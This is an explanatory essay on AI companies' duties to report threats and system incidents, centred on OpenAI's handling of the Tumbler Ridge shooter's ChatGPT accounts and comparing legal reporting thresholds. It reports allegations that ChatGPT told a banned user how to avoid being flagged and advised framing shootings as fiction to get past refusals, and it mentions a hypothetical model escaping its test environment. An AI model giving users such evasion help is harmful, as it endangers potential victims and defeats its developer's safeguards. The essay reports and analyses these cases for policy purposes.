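# Mandatory incident reporting by AI developers: setting thresholds, protecting privacy, and the role of Canada's AI minister

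## The two kinds of report and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty on a company to tell a public body when something dangerous has happened or looks as if it might. Airlines and drug makers have had such duties for decades, but the idea is recent for companies that develop artificial intelligence. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that partly address it, and in early December 2026 a committee of Canada's House of Commons was still studying Bill C-34, a proposed law on digital safety. A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, shaped the current debate in Canada. An 18-year-old killed eight people there on 10 February 2026. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had closed an account belonging to the killer eight months earlier and had not told the police.

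### Two duties under one name

People use "incident reporting" for two duties that have little else in common. In a threat report, a company tells the police that a user may be about to harm someone. The danger is the person, and the AI system is only where the company came across them. In a system incident report, a company tells a public authority that its AI system caused serious harm, nearly did so, or escaped the limits its developer had set. Here the danger comes from the system, and there may be no ill-meaning user. For example, a model might get out of its test environment overnight while nobody is using it.

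The usual vocabulary blurs the distinction between the two kinds of report. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) brought the Tumbler Ridge account to light, and its text is included in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. The catalogue lists the case as an incident like any other, but the entry's title concerns OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the police about a user.

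Threat reports go to the police because officers may need to visit someone that day. In Tumbler Ridge, the police are the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that also does local policing in much of the country. A system incident report is better suited to a regulator or a technical safety body, which can demand a fix, warn other developers and look for the same fault elsewhere.

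The reporting deadline, the time allowed between learning of an event and reporting it, differs for the same reason. A threat report loses most of its value once the attack begins, and the company seldom knows when that will be, so the deadline needs to be measured in hours. Many system incidents are already over when the developer discovers them, so the authority can often wait some days for a decent account of the cause, unless the harm is still spreading.

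The two duties differ most in how they affect privacy. A threat report gives the police a person's name and things that person typed believing nobody was reading, even though the person may have committed no crime. A system incident report mostly exposes the company's own security weaknesses, test results and trade secrets. It may include users' conversations, but the company can often remove the names without making the report less useful. A false positive, in which a company reports a person or event as dangerous when it was not, sends police to an innocent person's home under the first duty but wastes some staff time under the second.

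Engineers also value near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because the same fault may cause harm next time. Threat reports have no clear equivalent. If the police visit a user and no violence follows, usually nobody can tell whether the visit prevented it or the user was never going to act.

### The four parts of a threshold

Each duty needs a reporting threshold, the test that decides whether a company must report an event. It has four parts: how grave the harm must be, how likely, how near in time, and how certain the company must be before it acts. Likelihood, the chance that the harm will happen, is easily confused with certainty, the quality of the evidence behind that estimate. A reviewer with a year of messages to read may be quite sure that the chance of violence is about one in fifty, while a reviewer with a single ambiguous sentence may guess one in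 two on almost no evidence.

Suppose a law requires chatbot companies to report a user when they have reasonable grounds to believe there is a serious chance that the user will kill or badly injure someone within seven days. Over several weeks, a man at a remote work camp tells a chatbot that he will run down a named former supervisor with his truck when his contract ends in three months. The harm is grave enough, the chance looks serious, and weeks of consistent messages give the company reasonable grounds. But the company doesn't have to report him, because the danger is three months away. Without the seven-day limit, it would have to call the police now.

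The degree of certainty a law requires can also decide the outcome. Suppose the seven days are restored and the man's contract ends on Friday, but the company has only one message, which could be a line from a short story. The company probably lacks grounds to *believe* in the danger, but a law that required only grounds to *suspect* it might well make the company report him.

A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's own test in June 2025 was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. "Serious physical harm" sets how grave the harm must be, and "imminent" sets how soon it must be expected. "Credible" has to cover both likelihood and certainty, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever is reading the messages.

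The four parts also apply to system incidents, but not all equally. Once a harm has occurred, its likelihood and imminence are no longer in question. The remaining questions are how severe the harm was and how sure the developer must be that its system caused it. Likelihood matters again for near misses.

### From the banned account to the shooting

The most reliable source for what OpenAI did is a letter of 26 February 2026 from O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026) confirmed that an automated system had detected the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later carried out the shooting. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral, which means passing a user's information to police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 and made no referral.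 O'Leary wrote that, from what the company could see at the time, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning".

OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered alerting the police between the flag and the ban, but the details of what happened inside the company are less settled. They come from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. These people said that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some of the employees reportedly read the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to contact Canadian police. The leaders decided against it.

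People now suing OpenAI go further. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes complaints alleging that the company's investigators judged the account a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane, overruled them. At least one complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision and denied that public relations played any role. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him. In the passages that Bond quotes, Kwon did not address whether the investigators had recommended a referral. That allegation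 matters more for the design of a reporting duty. If the investigators did recommend a referral, trained reviewers thought the case met the test and somebody senior disagreed. Otherwise, the test itself may have kept the case from the police.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for catching people who return after a ban, but according to O'Leary, it found the second account only after the killer's name became public. The plaintiffs say that she used the same device for both accounts, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). If so, the failure to detect the second account sooner is harder to excuse, but a duty to report cannot cover an account that a company does not know it has.

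Others besides OpenAI had seen warning signs. In April, the American magazine Mother Jones (2026) reported that Van Rootselaar had been hospitalized involuntarily, had viewed a lot of violent and extremist material online, and had been visited by police in 2023 after starting a fire at home while on drugs. Police once took guns from the house and later returned them. The authorities have said that she did not use those guns in the attack.

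On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an education assistant, and then herself. At least 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI contacted RCMP investigators only after the shootings, the force confirmed to The Canadian Press for *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026). The order of events over the next two days angered the province. CFJC Today's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented ‘horrific’ Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports the timeline given by David Eby, the premier of British Columbia. Company representatives happened to have meetings with provincial officials on 10 and 11 February about a possible office in the province. The second took place a couple of hours after police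 had named the shooter. Nobody from OpenAI mentioned the shooter's account at either meeting. On 12 February the company asked Eby's principal secretary how to reach the RCMP. Eby's timeline does not show whether the people at the second meeting knew about the account. The province said in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) that OpenAI did not tell any member of government it might have evidence when it asked for the contact.

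### What came out later

The public learned of the banned account from The Wall Street Journal on 20 February. Within days Solomon had summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. In the letter that followed, O'Leary said that under revised criteria the company would refer the same account to police if it found it today. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a letter to the town's local paper, which a company spokesperson confirmed was genuine (Fortune, 2026). "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", he wrote (Michigan Public, 2026). Altman thus acknowledged that the company knew of the account and did not alert police, but OpenAI has never said that the account met its criteria for referral at the time.

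Seven families sued in April and thirty more people who were at the school sued in September. Almost nothing was public about the chatbot's replies until 24 September, when Mother Jones published an article by Mark Follman, its national affairs editor. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Follman had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter. He reported that Van Rootselaar used the second account to tell ChatGPT about the ban on the first, and that the chatbot's replies explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged her and how she could avoid being flagged again. He also reported long violent fantasies, discussion of weapons, and exchanges that continued until the day of the attack. ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but by Follman's account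 she got round the refusals by repeating the requests or slightly rewording them.

The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) pointed out that the article did not disclose its sources, and that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. Prime Minister Mark Carney nonetheless said on 29 September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether he meant the bill already before Parliament or a new one.

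Much firmer evidence became public in December. OpenAI had asked a federal court in California to keep the chat logs sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, apart from narrow redactions that include advice on weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The unsealed complaints, made public on 8 December, quote the conversations directly, so the evidence for such exchanges no longer rests on one magazine's unnamed sources. However, the plaintiffs chose the quotations, and they still have to prove their claim that ChatGPT helped to bring about the attack. OpenAI has moved to dismiss the case, citing users' right under the American constitution to receive information. It has also pointed out that ChatGPT urged Van Rootselaar more than 500 times to seek outside help, a figure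 that Harrison Dupré's *Mass Murderer's Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (2026) takes from The Wall Street Journal.

Two of the exchanges bear on the threshold. Johnson (2026), in *‘Barbie with a body count’*, describes a message from spring 2025, and so probably from the first account, in which Van Rootselaar wrote that she thought about a mass-casualty attack and enjoyed the thought, but had not acted on it. The message is extremely grave, but it includes no victim, place or date. In another exchange, which Johnson does not date, she named a shopping mall and wrote that she was going to carry out a shooting there. If that exchange came before the ban and OpenAI's reviewers saw it, their finding of no credible planning is hard to defend, but if it came from the second account, it has no bearing on the June 2025 decision.

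### Why the case concerns users and leaves system failures aside

In June 2025 OpenAI held information about a person that no Canadian law required it to report. The country's privacy statute says that a company "may" disclose personal information to the authorities where it sees a risk of significant harm, but leaves the choice to the company, as Global News' *Minister ‘disappointed’ in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* (2026) explains. The first duty addresses that gap, and Canadian politicians quickly focused on it. The federal ministers who met OpenAI said that any action would focus on the threshold for telling police, and Eby asked for a single national threshold. Alan Mackworth, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CFJC Today that AI companies should have obligations like those of teachers and doctors, who must report suspected child abuse.

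A duty to report system failures would have changed nothing that June. No AI system had yet hurt anyone, and the automated detection had worked, flagging the account for human reviewers. However strict a rule Parliament passed on escaped models and near misses, a company in OpenAI's position could still ban the user without telling the police.

The chat logs complicate this. The plaintiffs also claim that OpenAI knowingly released a defective product, and a chatbot that helps a banned user get around its maker's safeguards has failed in the ordinary sense of the word. On that view, the same conversations could call for a report to the police about the user and another to a regulator about the model. But the second report would depend on showing that the model's replies contributed to the deaths, which the court has not decided, and OpenAI says it did not know of the second account until after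 the attack. The case therefore offers almost no evidence about what a developer would count as a failure under a system incident rule, whom it would tell, or how fast.

It also doesn't prove that a threat report would have saved anyone. Mother Jones judged in April that this was difficult to know because the authorities already had so many warnings. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the magazine that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police do not always respond well to the reports they get. The plaintiffs, however, argue in filings described by NPR that officers who already knew the household and had once removed guns from it might have seen at once that a referral from OpenAI called for action. Their argument seems more plausible, since a report is most useful to someone who already knows the rest of the case. But it holds only if the referral would have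 reached those officers and they were still worried about her in the summer of 2025.

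## How AI companies decide whether to tell the police about a user

An AI company makes several decisions about a conversation before it tells the police, and it can end the case at any of them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the order for ChatGPT. Software flags a conversation, trained staff read it, the company decides what to do about the account, and in a small share of cases it then decides whether to tell the police. In practice, it matters just as much that someone finds the right police force and that the company notices if a banned user comes back.

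### Flagging, reading and banning

OpenAI scans what users write and how they behave with several tools at once. They include classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. Somebody has to choose how suspicious a message must look before these tools raise a flag, and O’Leary promised Solomon that OpenAI would reassess those settings periodically. If the company sets the bar too high, it will miss dangerous users and probably not find out. Nobody reads a conversation that the software passed over, so the miss comes to light only when police name a suspect and someone searches for the account. (Staff could read a random sample of unflagged chats to estimate how many they miss, but they would be reading the private messages of people who had done nothing to attract attention.)

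The software also finds only what the company has decided to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation in early 2025, and the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. By June it had some means of detecting violence, since it flagged the Tumbler Ridge account. Even a system designed to detect violence can struggle when a user's messages look harmless individually or when a user presents a plan as a story. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to describe mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. That advice was about getting past the chatbot's refusals, but it would probably help a user evade a classifier too.

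The people who review a flag see the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules, or escalate it for closer study. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to review. A backlog is easy to measure as the time between a flag and the first human reading. A wrong dismissal is harder to catch, unless a second reviewer rereads some of the dismissed cases without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

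When OpenAI finds a serious enough breach, it aims to cut off the user's access immediately, and the user can appeal. Most of these actions, including bans for violence, are known only to the company and the user. A ban stops someone from using ChatGPT to prepare an attack, at least on that account, but it does nothing for a possible victim, and the company can no longer monitor the person it was worried about. A user can complain about a wrongful ban, but nobody complains when the company should have made a referral to the police and didn't, because nobody outside the company knows there was a decision.

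OpenAI has since added steps short of a ban. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor, according to Judge Corley's ruling. An alert might therefore have been possible in a case like hers, but only if a parent had linked the accounts.

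### The referral test, before and after

OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases in more depth and rates the risk against "structured criteria", which the April post does not list. The post gives only the final test for notifying the police, which is whether conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

That wording has shifted. According to O'Leary, reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. OpenAI's earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, said the company "may" refer a case to police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It added that the company was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. By April 2026, OpenAI had changed "may refer" to "notify" and removed "serious physical" from before "harm", though the adjectives in a company's blog posts don't support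 strong conclusions.

O'Leary described a more substantial change in February. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will treat the danger as imminent. Reviewers had apparently been looking for something like a plan. They can now infer the danger from less evidence, and mental health and behavioural experts help them with difficult cases.

This change mainly lowers the certainty that OpenAI requires, which is one of the four parts of a threshold. Formally, the harm must still be imminent. Yet OpenAI would now refer Van Rootselaar's account, and she attacked about eight months after the ban. Perhaps she was close to acting in June 2025 and held back. If she wasn't, OpenAI is using "imminent" much more loosely than the word suggests, and it would have to apply the same loose meaning to everyone else who writes as she did.

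Looser criteria also don't help if reviewers recommend a referral and someone senior overrules them, as the lawsuits allege. That failure would show up only in a written record of who recommended what and who decided. Officers may discover the opposite failure, a needless referral, when they visit and find nothing to worry about, but the company can learn from it only if the police report back.

### The other promises of February and March

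OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police "several months" before the letter of 26 February, and so before the shooting, as Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) also notes. O'Leary did not make clear whether the criteria in force before 10 February were already loose enough to cover the banned account. If they were, OpenAI had not gone back to check an account that met its own test for referral.

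A review of past cases would address this gap, but the letter did not promise one. Solomon and Altman discussed the idea in a video call the following week, and Solomon said afterwards that Altman had agreed to review previously flagged cases and report to the RCMP any that met the new standard. A company spokesperson, asked about the call for BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, did not specifically confirm this. The referral total that OpenAI released in October does not separate old cases from new ones, so it does not show whether the review happened.

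In the letter, O'Leary also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, referrals to local helplines, and "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". Solomon objected the next day that the company had given no detailed plan for doing any of this. After the call, he said OpenAI had also committed to assess how to include Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing in the review of high-risk Canadian cases, and to write a report on its systems for spotting repeat violators. Solomon intended to pass the report to the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

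### Finding the right police force

The promise of a direct contact matters because two days after the shooting, OpenAI was still asking the premier's office how to reach the RCMP. A company with users all over the world also has to work out where a person is and which police force covers that place. When OpenAI's practice of calling the police began to draw wide attention, Futurism asked how the company establishes a user's location. It also raised the risk of swatting, in which someone poses as another person and makes violent threats so that armed officers raid that person's home. Many of its readers feared what armed police might do to someone in a mental health crisis.

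A 2026 case in Florida shows the route a referral can take. In March, a 25-year-old man began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages soon turned into threats of rape, murder and suicide. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the Palm Beach County sheriff's office, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on USA Today. Officers then checked on the former girlfriend, who had saved many screenshots of his harassment, and arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

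The referral seems to have worked well here, partly because the police could compare the messages with evidence from the woman herself. However, the man wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month, and *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean report of the same case, dates that message to March. If that is right, his deadline had passed weeks before the sheriff's office received anything. The delay could have arisen at any point from the first flag to the FBI's handover, and only a log with the time of each step would show where. The Korean report also shows how hard such messages are to interpret. The man told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns.

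In the second case, described in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, and the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt through his lawyer.

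In both cases, investigators received the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian lawyer has made this part of the defence. The complaint is reasonable, because a threat can read very differently if the chatbot had proposed a role-play two lines earlier. The officer who read the Florida messages was nonetheless confident that they went beyond venting and showed rehearsal and planning. Leaving out the replies also keeps the police from seeing whether the chatbot encouraged the user. A company might prefer that, though neither case shows that OpenAI left them out for that reason.

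### When a banned user returns

OpenAI tries to ban a user's other accounts along with the first and to stop the person from opening new ones. This failed with Van Rootselaar, and the company found out only after the shooting. A company that sees no returning users can't tell from that alone whether it has stopped them all or failed to recognise them. It could test its detection by having staff try to open new accounts after a mock ban, using the same tricks as real users. The drawback of better detection is that the company has to keep identifying details about people it has banned.

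### What the statement about the banned account proves

O'Leary's assurance that the new protocol would catch the June 2025 account in effect concedes that a workable rule could have caught the case. But it is weak evidence that the new rule is a good one. OpenAI already knew the user was a killer when it made the statement, and the same letter promised to adjust the criteria in light of the killings. Almost any loosening of the criteria would catch that account, including a rule that sent every violent message to the police.

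To judge the new criteria, we would also need to know how many other accounts they would pick out. Suppose OpenAI mixed this account, with the name removed, into a thousand that it had banned for violence, and asked reviewers who did not know the case to apply the criteria. The criteria would look impressive if the reviewers referred this account and nine others, but if they referred six hundred others as well, the criteria would be close to useless to the police, even though OpenAI's statement would still be true. The review of past cases that Solomon described would provide an approximate count if OpenAI carried it out and published the result.

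Outsiders can now check a little more than they could in February, because the chat logs are largely unsealed. An independent expert could read much of what Van Rootselaar wrote and judge how alarming it was. But to assess OpenAI's decision, the expert would still need the structured criteria and a record of which messages OpenAI's reviewers saw in June 2025.

### Published counts and Anthropic's practice

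OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day worldwide. Rijo points out that the company did not name the countries or agencies, say how many cases led to an arrest, or give a figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports, one of them about the Brazilian farmer. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, but OpenAI has not committed to including referral counts by country.

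Emergency requests from governments are easy to mistake for referrals, but in these cases the authorities approach the company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 such requests for January to June 2026. OpenAI reported ten for the preceding six months and disclosed data in one of those cases. Under a separate rule for these requests, the company may disclose data without legal process if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2026).

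The same page shows that OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. American law requires companies to report child exploitation material, and OpenAI publishes the exact total, while referrals to police about possible violence are voluntary and the only public figure for them is a rounded number for one quarter. The difference in volume proves little by itself, because software can recognise a known illegal image far more easily than a person can judge a threat.

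Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also refers users to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two referrals within six weeks and found no published threshold for either. In one, a user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) later found police records of at least nine reports that Anthropic made in 2026 about threats to its staff and offices. Five of the threats came in conversations with Claude, and the company gave police identifying information about the users, even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible.

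That appears to be a lower bar than OpenAI's, which requires a credible risk. But in these cases Anthropic was reporting threats against itself, as any employer might, so they do not show what it would do about a user who threatened a stranger. A company may be more willing to call the police when its own people are in danger than when strangers are.

### What a voluntary policy leaves open

OpenAI relaxed its criteria when it chose to and could tighten them again the same way, for instance if a wrongful raid brought bad publicity. This freedom has some value, since the company changed its test within months of the ban, whereas Parliament was still studying a bill ten months after the shooting. But users cannot know what will get their words reported to the police, and when a company hasn't reported someone, the police cannot tell what that means.

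Checking a company's referral decisions from outside is slow, even for an official with legal powers. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and practices and for its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar. The company did not comply, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), a Canadian Press report. The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the material. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation concerns how the chatbot uses personal information in its replies, so it might reveal little about referrals to police even if the commissioner wins.

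If each company writes its own rules, the same message might bring a police visit when typed into one chatbot and nothing when typed into another. Solomon said in February that he would meet other AI companies to seek a consistent approach. Eby wanted his national threshold to carry penalties. *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (Osman, 2026) reports that he told reporters companies could not be trusted to set their own thresholds, especially when they faced no consequences for falling short. Taylor Owen, who directs a centre on media and technology at McGill University and advises the federal government on online safety, told Osman that Ottawa was wrong to use the threat of regulation to get companies to regulate themselves. He thinks regulation should make them comply.

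## Writing the legal threshold for reporting a user's threat

If regulation is to make companies comply, as Owen wants, it has to state when they must report. Courts and legislatures have been writing similar thresholds for fifty years, for therapists, internet hosts, email providers and others. Five of their wordings are useful models. All five are older than ChatGPT, and they differ on most of what mattered in the Tumbler Ridge case, including whether anyone has to report at all.

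### Rules that require action

The oldest of the five is a therapist's duty. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but he clearly meant Tatiana Tarasoff. According to her parents' complaint, campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned her, and he killed her on 27 October. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California allowed her parents to sue the therapists for failing to warn her.

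Under that ruling, a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist concludes, or a competent therapist would have concluded, that a patient "presents a serious danger of violence to another". This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The ruling sets no time limit on the danger, and Poddar waited almost ten weeks before killing Tarasoff. The psychologist had called the police, but that did not automatically satisfy the duty, which weakens the case for citing *Tarasoff* as a model for police referrals.

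The American Psychiatric Association and other bodies told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The judges accepted that prediction is difficult but called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. They also held that a therapist who uses ordinary professional skill is not negligent just because the prediction turns out to be wrong. That protection would be hard to extend to an AI company, because courts can judge a therapist's prediction against professional standards, and no comparable standards exist for people who review chat logs. A legislature would have to write them itself or tell a regulator to do it.

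Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, meaning companies that store material for their users. Such a company must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities when it "becomes aware of any information giving rise to a suspicion" that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. According to the *FAQs* from Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, this duty has applied to hosting services of every size since February 2024, and the Act does not list the crimes it covers. Each company has to judge for itself whether a message shows a threat to life or safety. Suicide is not a crime in Germany, so companies there have no duty under Article 18 to report a user who announces a suicide.

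Article 18 requires only suspicion, which is a low degree of certainty, but a suspected future crime must be "likely", which is a fairly high probability. Read literally, the article requires a company to report if it suspects, even on thin evidence, that a killing is probable, but not if it sees only a small chance of a killing, however good its evidence.

Canada already requires internet services to report a different type of crime. Under the Parliament of Canada's *An Act respecting the mandatory reporting of Internet child sexual abuse* (2011), a service must notify the police "as soon as feasible" once it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone is using or has used it to commit an offence involving child sexual abuse material. The Act covers only present and past offences, so the company doesn't have to predict whether someone will commit one.

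The Act is perhaps more useful as a model for the provisions that accompany the threshold. Nobody can sue a company for a notification made in good faith. A company that knowingly fails to notify faces a fine of up to $10,000 for a first offence, rising to $100,000 from the third. A company that does notify must keep the related data for 21 days. In 2026 Parliament passed amendments that lengthen that period to a year and extend the Act to services for "interpersonal communication", but they had not taken effect by late June. The new wording doesn't obviously cover chatbots, because a chatbot conversation has only one person in it. The amended definition of hosting might cover them, since it includes content regardless of who originated it.

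### Rules that only permit it

Canada's leading test for threats of violence comes from *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a Supreme Court of Canada case about lawyer-client confidentiality. A lawyer sent a man accused of sexually assaulting a prostitute to a psychiatrist, and told the man that the law protected the conversation. The man described detailed plans to murder prostitutes in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside. When the psychiatrist learned that the sentencing judge would not hear his opinion, he asked a court to declare that he could disclose it, and the Supreme Court allowed him to.

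The judges held that secrecy gives way when a person or group who can be identified faces an "imminent risk of serious bodily harm or death". They told courts to consider the seriousness, clarity and imminence of the danger, and to weigh each according to the case. Clarity applies to the target as well as the evidence. The wording in a 2020 Ontario judgment, excerpted in Alexi's *Can solicitor-client privilege be set aside in the interest of public safety?*, is "a clear risk to an identifiable person or group of persons".

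The first judge in *Smith v. Jones* ordered the psychiatrist to tell the police. British Columbia's Court of Appeal changed the order into a permission, and the Supreme Court left it that way. A drafter who turned the test into a duty would restore the obligation that the appeal court removed. The judges also let the psychiatrist disclose only what public safety required, and three dissenters would have let him share only his opinion, not the man's confession. A chatbot company faces an equivalent choice between sending the police a reviewer's assessment and sending the messages themselves. Article 18, by contrast, requires "all relevant information available".

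American federal law also leaves the decision to the company. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2702* generally forbids communication and remote computing services from disclosing what their customers write. Under an exception in paragraph (b)(8), a provider "may divulge" messages to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. The text doesn't require that honest belief to be reasonable. OpenAI uses nearly the same words in its rule for governments' emergency requests.

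An earlier version required a reasonable belief and an "immediate" danger. Congress dropped both requirements in 2002, although "without delay" still rules out a danger that can wait. The statute also requires the Attorney General to report to Congress every year on the disclosures that the Justice Department receives this way, including the reasons for disclosure in cases that closed without criminal charges. Canada could adopt a similar requirement for threat reports. A case that closes without charges isn't necessarily a false positive, but the reasons would show outsiders what companies treat as an emergency.

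The Stored Communications Act, which includes section 2702, may not apply to ChatGPT. Judge Corley found in the order of 3 December that OpenAI had not shown that it does, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). If the Act doesn't apply, OpenAI needs no exception to call the police, because the Act never barred it from doing so.

The table compares the five rules by the four parts of a threshold and by what they make a company or professional do.

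| Rule | Harm | Likelihood | Nearness | Certainty | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tarasoff* | Violence to another person | "Serious danger" | No limit | Therapist concludes it, or should have | Must protect the victim |
| *Smith v. Jones* | Death or serious bodily harm to an identifiable person or group | Clear risk | Imminent | Clear on the facts | May disclose |
| Article 18 | Crime threatening life or safety | "Likely", if still to come | No limit | Suspicion | Must report |
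| Section 2702(b)(8) | Death or serious physical injury | "Danger", no level given | Cannot wait | Good-faith belief | May disclose |
| Canada's 2011 Act | Child sexual abuse material offence | No prediction needed | Present or past | Reasonable grounds to believe | Must notify police |

### Whether a company has to look for threats

None of these rules requires anyone to search. The Canadian Act is the furthest from doing so, since nothing in it "requires or authorizes a person to seek out" the material. The duty in Article 18 depends on what a company already knows. A duty written this way would apply to OpenAI, which scans its users' conversations, but largely not to a competitor that chose not to scan. It might also lead some companies to scan less.

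*Tarasoff* closes part of that gap, because a therapist who should have seen the danger is liable for missing it. But a therapist only has to pay attention to patients they are already treating. If a legislature applied the same standard to every chatbot user, companies would have good reason to read as many private messages as they could. A narrower standard could hold a company responsible for what a competent reviewer would have concluded, but only about conversations its staff had opened.

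The drafter also has to say whose awareness counts. If a flag from the software is enough, a company could become "aware" of a threat before anyone has read it. But a company with a long review backlog can stay unaware for weeks if only a human reading counts. The law could give the company a fixed time to read serious flags and a separate reporting deadline that starts after the reading. The existing wordings are of little help because "promptly", "as soon as feasible" and "without delay" don't specify a number of hours.

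### Whether Article 18 covers a chatbot

Article 18 applies to a chatbot company only if it provides a hosting service, which the Digital Services Act defines as storing information provided by a user at the user's request. ChatGPT keeps conversations that users can reopen later, so the user's half of a conversation, which contains the threat, seems to fit this definition. But people go to a chatbot for its replies, which the company's own model writes, and they may hardly notice that it stores anything. The German police also ask companies for the time of publication, a detail that makes sense for a social network post but very little sense for a private chat.

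The European Commission has reviewed how Article 18 works but has not settled whether it covers chatbots. It ran a consultation from November 2025 to January 2026 and published its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026) in March. In the questionnaire, reproduced in BSA's *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA*, the Commission acknowledges that the article "remains open for interpretation in certain areas", such as which crimes count and what information companies must send. The status of chatbots seems at least as unclear. A cautious company would probably treat stored conversations as covered, but a Canadian drafter can avoid the question by naming chatbots in the definition of the services that must report.

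### One user under five rules

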